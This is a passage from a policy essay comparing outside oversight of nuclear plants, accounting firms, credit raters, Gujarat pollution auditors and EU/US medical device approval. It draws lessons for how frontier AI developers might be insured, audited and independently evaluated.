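Other explanations are possible. Owners lose money whenever a plant stops, so they had a reason to prevent shutdowns even without inspections. Engineers were gaining experience with the reactors. Some of the worst plants in the first period may have had bad luck, in which case their results would have improved anyway. One of them, Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, did not run at all in 1986–91, so it is missing from the final comparison.

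The measure is also imperfect. Before the accident, Three Mile Island Unit 1 had the lowest risk of unplanned shutdowns of any plant in the sample, yet it stood beside the reactor that melted and had the same owner. A good record on small failures is evidently a poor guide to the chance of a very large one.

The reforms as a whole probably reduced routine failures, and INPO probably contributed. Camacho mentions a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work. But the evidence does not show that INPO would have achieved the same result alone. Ellis, who led INPO, said in a presentation that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

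### A weaker regulator behind INPO

The NRC itself has sometimes been slow to act. GAO's *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* found that the agency had let long-standing problems persist at some plants, partly because it relied on the owners' promises to fix them. INPO's existence can also lead the NRC to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from 10 a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar ones. But by 1991 GAO found no evidence that the agency was still using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

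The same temptation has returned, and the NRC is now less independent. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without showing misconduct or neglect. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) explains that the ruling also covers the NRC. President Trump had already dismissed one NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson. The White House wants faster licensing, and the NRC is moving resources from oversight to licensing. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

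He may be right about that, but Peach Bottom shows why it is a poor reason to inspect less. INPO inspected that plant intrusively too, but the company's changes in response did not solve the problem, and the NRC had to shut the plant. If the NRC relies on INPO to find problems and INPO relies on the NRC to make owners fix them, weakening the NRC also makes INPO less effective.

*The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), an essay by the law professor Jud Mathews in The Regulatory Review, argues that accidents are now more likely unless others compensate. The NRC still has a legal duty to protect the public, and courts can overturn a licence that breaches that duty, but they usually act only after the agency has decided. A president could also use the new power over the NRC to demand stricter regulation, though the current one has asked for speed. Mathews wants the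 industry to do more of its own risk analysis, and he expects insurers to raise premiums for companies that don't.

### Insurance under the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear insurers can fill this role because of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs who pays when a reactor harms the public. Each operator must buy private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that policy covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute to a shared pool, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The Act caps the industry's total liability, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any damage above the cap.

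The pool gives owners a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power and a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise that they were insuring each other. This is probably part of the explanation, but the utilities also had reason to fear new regulation and the loss of public trust. The limit on liability weakens the owners' financial interest in safety, since they will not pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

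In 1991 the companies that insured plants against claims by the public did not receive INPO's reports. NEIL did, and it covered the owners' losses, such as damaged equipment and the cost of replacement electricity. So the insurer with the best information was protecting the utilities' finances, and the public benefited only to the extent that the same precautions protect both.

### Could insurers regulate AI developers?

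Insurance can make people careless because somebody else will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more, or refusing to cover them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these efforts make companies more careful than they would be without insurance.

Trout answers that two conditions must hold. First, something must be causing companies to take too little care. They may be unable to pay for the harm they could cause, expect a government bailout, feel pressure to beat competitors, or be overconfident. Second, the insurer must be able and willing to correct this, which depends on the kind of customer, risk, insurer and insurance market. Competing insurers, for instance, sometimes underprice a risk to win business. Trout thinks insurance has the most to offer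 for catastrophes that hurt people other than the product's buyers, since buyers who are harmed can take their business elsewhere.

Trout finds most of these problems among frontier AI developers. They are racing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. Existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude the failure of critical infrastructure and several other kinds of catastrophe, so the economy is largely uninsured against the worst AI accidents. Trout estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The technology giants could pay that much themselves, but he thought smaller developers, including Anthropic, might not be able to. Anthropic's valuation has since grown so much that it no longer belongs in that group.

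Trout doubts that useful insurance will appear without a law. He proposes a mandate that applies only to a few leading developers and only to catastrophic risks. It would encourage them to use a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its customers. It would bar pure captives, which are owned by the company they insure, because a developer using one would just be moving money between its own accounts. He prefers this to a broad mandate with shallow cover because insurers can do little to improve safety where customers and ordinary liability already give developers reason to be careful.

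A mutual would have reason to inspect its members, because all of them would pay for one member's accident. It would also have to set premiums with almost no record of past catastrophes. Nuclear insurers had a similar problem, but they could use the findings of INPO's experienced inspectors. An AI mutual would need to build or hire equivalent expertise. $20 billion is small compared with the damage that some researchers fear, so the public would still bear the largest losses. Trout accepts that insurers cannot cover human extinction, but he expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk as well.

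Trout also considers the objection that an insurance mandate could crowd out regulation. The NRC used INPO to justify fewer inspections, which suggests this danger is real. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a mandate, although he says the company did not fund the research.

### Do AI developers share a fate?

INPO's members cooperate because they believe one accident can ruin them all. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan gave them good reason to believe this, since it stalled plans for new American reactors and hastened Germany's exit from nuclear power. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to similarly damage the whole AI industry's reputation. A public backlash or a strict new law would affect every developer.

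But AI developers are direct competitors. In 1979 most American utilities served separate territories, so a company lost nothing by teaching another how to run its plant better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to the same customers, and if one had an accident, the others might gain business. Their models and safeguards are also trade secrets. The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners help pay for each other's accidents, but no similar law covers AI developers. A mandatory mutual insurer would give them some of the same shared interest in preventing accidents.

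In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argued that the differences between the two fields can be as instructive as the similarities. In this case, the differences suggest that AI developers will cooperate less than the nuclear utilities did unless a law or a serious accident pushes them to.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to INPO, but it does much less. It publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, including the advice on outside assessment described earlier. It has no known programme for sending its own inspectors into member companies, rating them and confronting their chief executives with the results. It also has no equivalent of the NRC behind it, since no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. Claims Journal (2010) reported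 that when a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

Even INPO is having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Most of the companies now planning reactors have never built one, and none of them owned one at the time of the 1979 accident. INPO's rules will not help prevent an accident at a company that stays outside, but INPO's members would still suffer the consequences.

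## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

INPO's members pay for their inspectors together, so a utility with a bad rating cannot hire a more lenient inspector. Most private auditors are in a weaker position because the company they examine chooses and pays them, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. Companies buy audits of their accounts this way, borrowers buy credit ratings, and factories in many countries buy pollution reports. Outside evaluators of AI models are also partly funded by the developers they evaluate, generally in combination with philanthropy, according to Brundage and colleagues.

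The conflict of interest is obvious, but it is hard to say how much damage it does. Many auditors are honest, and an auditor's reports are worth little once it has a reputation for lying. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the damage directly in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing the rules for about half of a group of factories and leaving them unchanged for the rest. Accounting has had the problem for longer, and American law dealt with it differently.

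### How accountants reviewed one another

Since the 1930s, US law has required companies with publicly traded shares to hire an outside accountant to check their accounts. Investors rely on the result, but before 2002 the company's managers usually chose the auditor and could also hire the same firm as a consultant. An auditor who refused to approve a doubtful figure risked losing both the audit and the consulting fees.

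The profession had its own system for catching bad work, a peer-review programme that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants ran from the late 1970s. Every three years, another firm examined each member's quality controls. The largest firms reviewed one another. Compared with a nuclear plant owner, a large audit firm had little to gain from exposing a careless rival that might later review it. The programme also had little power to punish anyone. Around the end of 2001, Deloitte gave a favourable review to Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms, after Andersen's client Enron had gone bankrupt.

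Enron, an energy trader, used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen also audited WorldCom, a telephone company, which disclosed in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, making losses look like profits. WorldCom's internal auditors had found the false entries, so being paid by a company evidently doesn't stop every auditor from speaking up. But investors were relying on Andersen, which had approved the accounts.

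All the partners in an audit firm share its reputation, but the loss of a client falls mostly on a few of them. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of the auditee-pays model, that a big firm would never risk its reputation for one client. Enron's fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm within a year, so by that argument Andersen should have been strict. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account than to Andersen as a whole.

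### A public supervisor for private auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, left auditing to private firms, and companies still pay the firms that audit them. But it moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to someone else after five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, also wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that it did not.

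The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines those that break the rules (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its budget.

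Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. Companies therefore pay for the supervision as well as the audit, but they can't choose their supervisor or withhold the fee after a harsh inspection. Congress made the supervisor independent of the companies' goodwill but did not do the same for the auditors.

### Do the inspections improve audits?

The PCAOB's effect within the United States is hard to measure because every auditor of a listed American company comes under its authority. Foreign companies with shares registered in the United States allow a comparison, because the PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments do not let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* uses this difference as a natural experiment, comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

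The auditors open to inspection did better on all three measures in the study. They warned more often that a client might not survive, and their clients reported serious weaknesses in financial controls more often and showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. More warnings might only mean that auditors had become more cautious, but the fall in apparent manipulation is harder to explain that way. A bigger limitation is that countries that keep inspectors out may also differ from those that admit them in their courts, their share markets or how strictly they supervise accountants themselves.

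A second kind of comparison avoids much of this problem. In 2005 the PCAOB began inspecting foreign auditors that had at least one client registered with the SEC. The accounting researcher Shroff used the start of these inspections to study what happens when investors have more reason to believe a company's accounts. Because only some auditors in a country had such a client, researchers can compare companies with and without a PCAOB-inspected auditor in the same country, industry and year. According to a summary by CAIA, an association of investment analysts, a study with this design found that companies whose auditors came under the inspection programme raised additional outside capital equal to 0.5 percent of their assets. They also increased their investment in things like buildings and equipment by 0.3 percent of assets. The effects were larger for companies that had previously found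 it harder to raise money, and they varied with what the inspectors reported about the auditor.

These effects are modest, though worth having across thousands of companies. They are changes in what investors and companies did with their money, which is only indirect evidence of whether the accounts were true. Both comparisons also test public inspection of auditors whom companies still chose and paid. They suggest that a good supervisor can improve a market with a conflict of interest, but we can't tell from them how much better the audits would be without the conflict.

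### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB is still operating, with less money and new leaders. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The fee on companies and brokers fell by 18.4 percent to $306 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee works like a tax and that supervision should not overburden businesses. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a chairman, Jim Logothetis, and three other new members. Logothetis spent 40 years at Ernst and Young, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects, and retired in 2019. He has the knowledge of auditing that a supervisor needs, but he gained it in the industry he now oversees.

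At its first open meeting under Logothetis, the new board asked for comments on possible changes to its inspection programme, and he told staff to ask which parts of a delayed standard on audit firms' quality controls were unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The board has also continued to write standards. In November 2026 it proposed changes to the rules on the assurances auditors give when a company sells securities, with comments due by January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026).

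National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over from the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors, though the SEC has not said so. The PCAOB brought fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and in March 2026 the SEC began hiring for a new group to investigate auditors. The change would have a practical advantage because the SEC, unlike the PCAOB, is not legally required to keep an investigation secret until it ends. The SEC's chief accountant complained that audit firms drag out PCAOB cases to delay the publicity. However, the SEC has lost 18 percent of its staff, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*.

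The companies cannot cut the PCAOB's income by themselves, but an SEC chairman who shares their concerns about cost can. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards that need government approval and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The new body's independence would depend heavily on who approves its budget.

### Who pays for bond ratings

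Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The big agencies once sold ratings to investors, but later began charging the borrowers who issue the bonds. An issuer could then approach several agencies and use the best rating it was offered, a practice known as ratings shopping. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that turned out to be very risky. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang showing that people at one agency were capable of better judgements than the ones it sold. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

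*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as we'd expect if the payments caused the increase.

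But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, after they started charging issuers. That would suggest that S&P had been too pessimistic before 1974, or that it learned more about companies once they became its customers. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that when investors pay, ratings can also lean toward what they would like, depending on what they hold. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping inflates ratings but doubts that banning issuer payments would make them accurate. If he is right, switching to another customer with its own interests would do little to fix the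 problem. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, auditors had no customer to please.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has about 5 percent of India's population, 19 percent of its manufacturing output, and some of its most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that government inspections were not controlling the pollution. It ordered the dirtier plants to hire and pay an outside firm to audit them every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, sampled air and waste water, and sent their findings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

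On paper, this system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and the board could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already required the regular change of auditor that the former SEC chairmen wanted for American companies.

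Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. People in the business said a plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time. The plants in the trial that still hired their own auditors reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At those prices many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The board assumed the reports were false and barely read them.

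### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that they judged subject to these audits. Most were textile factories. A lottery assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the existing rules during the trial, which ran in 2009 and 2010.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that these repeat checks could happen but not when. In the second year,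 the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Each of these changes would have had little effect alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients, even with a fixed fee. If nobody had repeated the readings, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and skipped the sampling, or taken a bribe. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of a real audit.

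### What the auditors reported

In the last audit season of the trial, the researchers also had the engineering colleges make unannounced visits to a sample of plants in both groups. This gave them two sets of readings from the same plants at nearly the same time. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit across eight air and water pollutants, estimated from the paper's regressions.

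| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the repeat check | 56% | 62% |
| Overstatement by auditors | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by roughly four-fifths. In the plants that chose their auditor, 73 percent of reported readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it). In the repeat checks, only 19 percent were in that range and 59 percent were above the limit. A factory can't control its smoke precisely enough to produce this pattern, so the auditors were evidently inventing figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Some still did so under the new rules. In the treatment group,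 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, against 14 percent in the repeat checks.

Of the 34 audit firms working in 2010, 15 had plants in both groups. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it had been assigned to the plant than when the plant had hired it, so the trial had not simply attracted more honest firms. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing an audit system, because it means that dishonest reporting came largely from the terms of the work and that choosing more honest auditors would not have been enough.

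The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, hint that the accuracy bonus and the checks on auditors' work may have had an effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. And auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately even at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they now realised that someone might check there too.

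### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

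This result is less certain than the one about the auditors. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants polluted somewhat less, but few plants went from breaking the law to obeying it.

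The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent when readings were more than ten times the limit. Once the board could expect accurate reports, the worst polluters faced the greatest risk of punishment. Honest audits would have reduced pollution in Gujarat's rivers much less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

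Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they called these figures tentative. They also warned that two years may be too short a test, because the colleges that repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat later adopted part of the package. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the state's revised audit scheme of January 2015 cited it. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the scheme required random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. In August 2025 India's national government issued Environment Audit Rules, which also assign auditors at random, according to a summary by TaxTMI. A government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies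 Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published in Law and Other Things, argues that the rules leave too much unclear about who has authority over what and give the public too little information. No comparable trial has tested the 2015 or 2025 rules, so we don't know whether they work as well as the full package did.

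### What carries over to AI audits

AI evaluators face the same basic conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to work with the evaluator again. Many evaluators are non-profits whose staff care a good deal about safety, and they may be harder to corrupt than a firm that sells pollution reports for less than the laboratory work costs. But good intentions offer limited protection when an organisation's future depends on its customer.

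Losing access to a developer's next model may hurt AI evaluators more than losing a fee, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this risk may push evaluators to soften their conclusions. Central funding would not remove that pressure. In Gujarat, the plants had to let the assigned auditor in. A similar scheme for AI, such as California's proposal to have officials assign evaluators to developers, would also need to give evaluators a legal right of access.

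The repeat checks are much harder to copy for AI. The concentration of a known pollutant has a true value, and everyone in Gujarat measured it with the same equipment and procedures. If an auditor's figure was repeatedly far below the college's, the auditor was careless or lying. AI evaluators have no such settled method. Two honest teams can reach different conclusions about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because one team used better prompts or more computing power, or had a different idea of what counts as help. Brundage and colleagues add that small differences in the version of a model or the way a test is run can change the result. A bonus for matching the repeat check might therefore reward auditors for following convention, when the most valuable finding would be one that nobody else had made.

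Some parts of an AI audit do have right answers, however. A checker can re-run a fixed test on the same version of the model, or confirm from the records that the auditor did the tests it described and reported the bad results along with the good. A supervisor could also test auditors' skill by giving several of them a model with a deliberately planted flaw and seeing who finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and waits to see whether the monitor reports it. Passing such a test wouldn't show that an auditor can find flaws nobody has thought of, but an auditor that misses the planted flaw probably shouldn't be judging frontier models.

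Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified for the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes, and that the private organisations specialise. Apollo Research mainly studies deception, for example, while SecureBio studies biological risks. If only one organisation is qualified for an audit, assigning it at random is the same as appointing it. Giving a developer a new auditor every year would also be wasteful if each one needs months to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated fields like financial auditing, and the same advice seems right for AI. Until more auditors are available, a public body could take the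 choice away from the developer by selecting the auditor itself.

A fixed fee is harder to set for AI audits than it was in Gujarat. The board there already had a price list for taking and analysing samples, so the researchers could work out what an honest audit cost. Nobody knows in advance how much probing a new AI model needs. An auditor on a fixed fee saves money by stopping early, and a repeat check can't easily prove that the auditor should have kept looking. A central fund could pay for the hours and computing power the auditor actually uses, up to a limit, though this could encourage auditors to take too long. Finding the money should be easier, since a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues. They list levies, insurers and funds run by regulators as possible sources, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence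 on how well each works.

Because the trial tested all its changes together, a government that copied only the cheapest could not expect the same results. AI developers would probably like central payment most, since it alone would make their audits look more independent while still letting them choose the auditor and limit what it sees. The plants in Gujarat could no longer choose their auditor or reward it for a good report, and the regulator could cut off their electricity.

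## Medical devices in Europe and the United States

A company that wants to sell a new heart valve in the European Union chooses its own examiner, unlike the factories in Gujarat that were assigned auditors. It hires and pays one of several dozen notified bodies, the private organisations that EU states authorise to assess products before sale. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the company can put a CE mark on the valve and sell it throughout the EU without a government agency's approval. To sell the same valve in the United States, the company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency. The company pays the FDA a fee too, but it can't choose a different reviewer.

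In both places, public authorities write the law, watch for problems after sale and punish offenders. In Europe, unlike in the United States, a private body both judges the evidence and, in effect, decides on release. INPO and the auditors in Gujarat never had the power to decide on release.

### Checks that rise with risk

The EU calls this process conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements. An outsider's share of the check depends on the device's risk class. The EU's four classes don't exactly match the three in the United States, but both systems apply the closest scrutiny to the devices that could do the most harm.

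| Risk | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a stethoscope | Class I: the maker usually declares conformity itself | Class I: mostly exempt from FDA review |
| Moderate, such as a CT scanner | Classes IIa and IIb: a notified body checks the maker's quality system and, for most devices, a sample of technical files | Class II: the FDA usually compares the device with one already on the market |
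| High, such as a replacement heart valve | Class III: the notified body also examines the design and clinical evidence for each device | Class III: the FDA is supposed to require clinical trials |

The American system is less strict than this table may suggest. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, reviewed research on both systems and reported that about two-thirds of newly marketed American devices were exempt from formal FDA evaluation. Most moderate-risk devices go through 510(k), a process in which the maker shows, without needing a clinical trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA also cleared 228 high-risk devices this way. Only about 1 percent of new devices went through the full process, premarket approval, and even then the evidence was often weak. Of 123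 studies supporting applications for heart and blood-vessel devices, 27 percent were randomised.

The FDA lets accredited outside firms review some 510(k) applications for low- and moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer pays the firm, which sends a recommendation to the FDA, and the agency makes the final decision. The programme is small and excludes the riskiest devices, which notified bodies do review in the EU.

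### The PIP breast implants

Several hundred thousand women around the world received breast implants from Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use.

PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, examined PIP's quality system, the procedures by which a company controls its design, purchasing and production. The EU moved breast implants into class III in 2003, and TÜV Rheinland then had to examine the design file as well. But the file described an approved medical silicone, so TÜV Rheinland could not tell from it that the factory was using something else. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the firm made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. It never inspected PIP's business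 records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came.

French surgeons reported to the national regulator that PIP implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010 the regulator's inspectors went to the factory, found the unapproved silicone and took the implants off the market. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The FDA had inspected the same factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and had sent the company a public warning letter about poor manufacturing. PIP kept its European certificate afterwards. The letter concerned a different product and doesn't prove that the FDA would have caught the later fraud.

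PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim compensation. Schmitt then lost in Germany's highest civil court. But in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable. French courts changed position several times before the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021.

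By then, 11 years had passed since the regulator's inspection. The threat of being sued may make notified bodies more careful, but while PIP was selling its implants, nobody could have said with confidence how serious that threat was. Under the judgments, a notified body had to investigate if it saw signs of fraud, but the ordinary checks that might have revealed such signs were optional, and an examiner that depends on its client's fees has little reason to do them.

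### Which system lets through more faulty devices?

PIP was one dishonest company, and fraud could defeat a state agency too, so researchers have to look at many devices to compare the systems. This was difficult because Europe had no public record of approvals. BCG's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011), which the device industry paid for, concluded that it could not compare recall rates without such a record, so it only counted recalls. Kramer and colleagues note that the number of serious recalls looked similar in Europe and America, although Europe had approved more devices.

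Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) got around part of the problem in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* by searching press releases and commercial databases for announcements. They found 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that had received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and followed them until January 2016. Of these, 232 were approved first in the EU, including 103 that did not have American approval. The other 77 were approved first in the United States.

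Safety alerts or recalls later affected 27 percent of the EU-first devices and 14 percent of the US-first ones. After adjusting for time, type of treatment, regulatory pathway and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the EU-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls of the US-first devices (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). Because the interval is wide, it is much clearer that the rate was higher than how much higher it was. For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

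This doesn't show that notified bodies did worse work than the FDA would have done on the same devices. Notified bodies approved every device in the sample, including the 77 that the FDA had approved first. Companies also chose where to launch. If they took their least proven designs to Europe because approval was easier there, the EU-first group would have had more problems under any examiner. A device that reached America later may have benefited from what its maker learned from European patients. The researchers wrote that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. But that harm is partly a result of the European system, which let companies sell products at that stage.

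Recalls are also a crude measure. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, studied 28,556 American devices and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those cleared through 510(k). The FDA examines the first group far more closely, so those devices are probably recalled more often because they are more dangerous to begin with. Hwang and colleagues' adjustments reduce this problem but can't remove every difference between the two groups.

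Kramer and colleagues describe a study of seven devices that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007, for reasons such as missing clinical data or flawed trials. Five of the seven had approval in Europe. The sample is tiny, but it includes cases where the two systems reached opposite conclusions about the same product.

### What American patients wait for

The drawback of the American system is delay, which almost entirely affects the riskiest devices. For products in Hwang and colleagues' sample that were approved in both places, the median gap was one month for devices that went through 510(k) and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) found gaps of three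 to seven years for new heart devices, and only seven of the 27 they studied had FDA approval.

If a device works, patients with failing hearts may die during a three-year delay, and a count of recalls leaves out those deaths. But a CE mark doesn't mean that patients get the device straight away. Hwang told TCTMD that, according to research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues, European sales of new devices tend to stay low until trial results appear. European doctors were often waiting for the trials that companies ran to satisfy the FDA. Their waiting reduced the benefit of early approval, and it meant Europe was relying on evidence that its own system did not require.

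Doctors often couldn't judge a device for themselves, because companies had published the main trial results for only 37 of the 75 devices that Hwang and colleagues classed as major innovations. Notified bodies did not supply the missing results. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email reply in which one notified body said that it was working on behalf of the manufacturer and regarded the clinical data as commercially sensitive. The FDA publishes much more about the devices it approves, so outsiders can check its decisions more easily, whichever system has the better examiners.

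### Fewer notified bodies and longer queues

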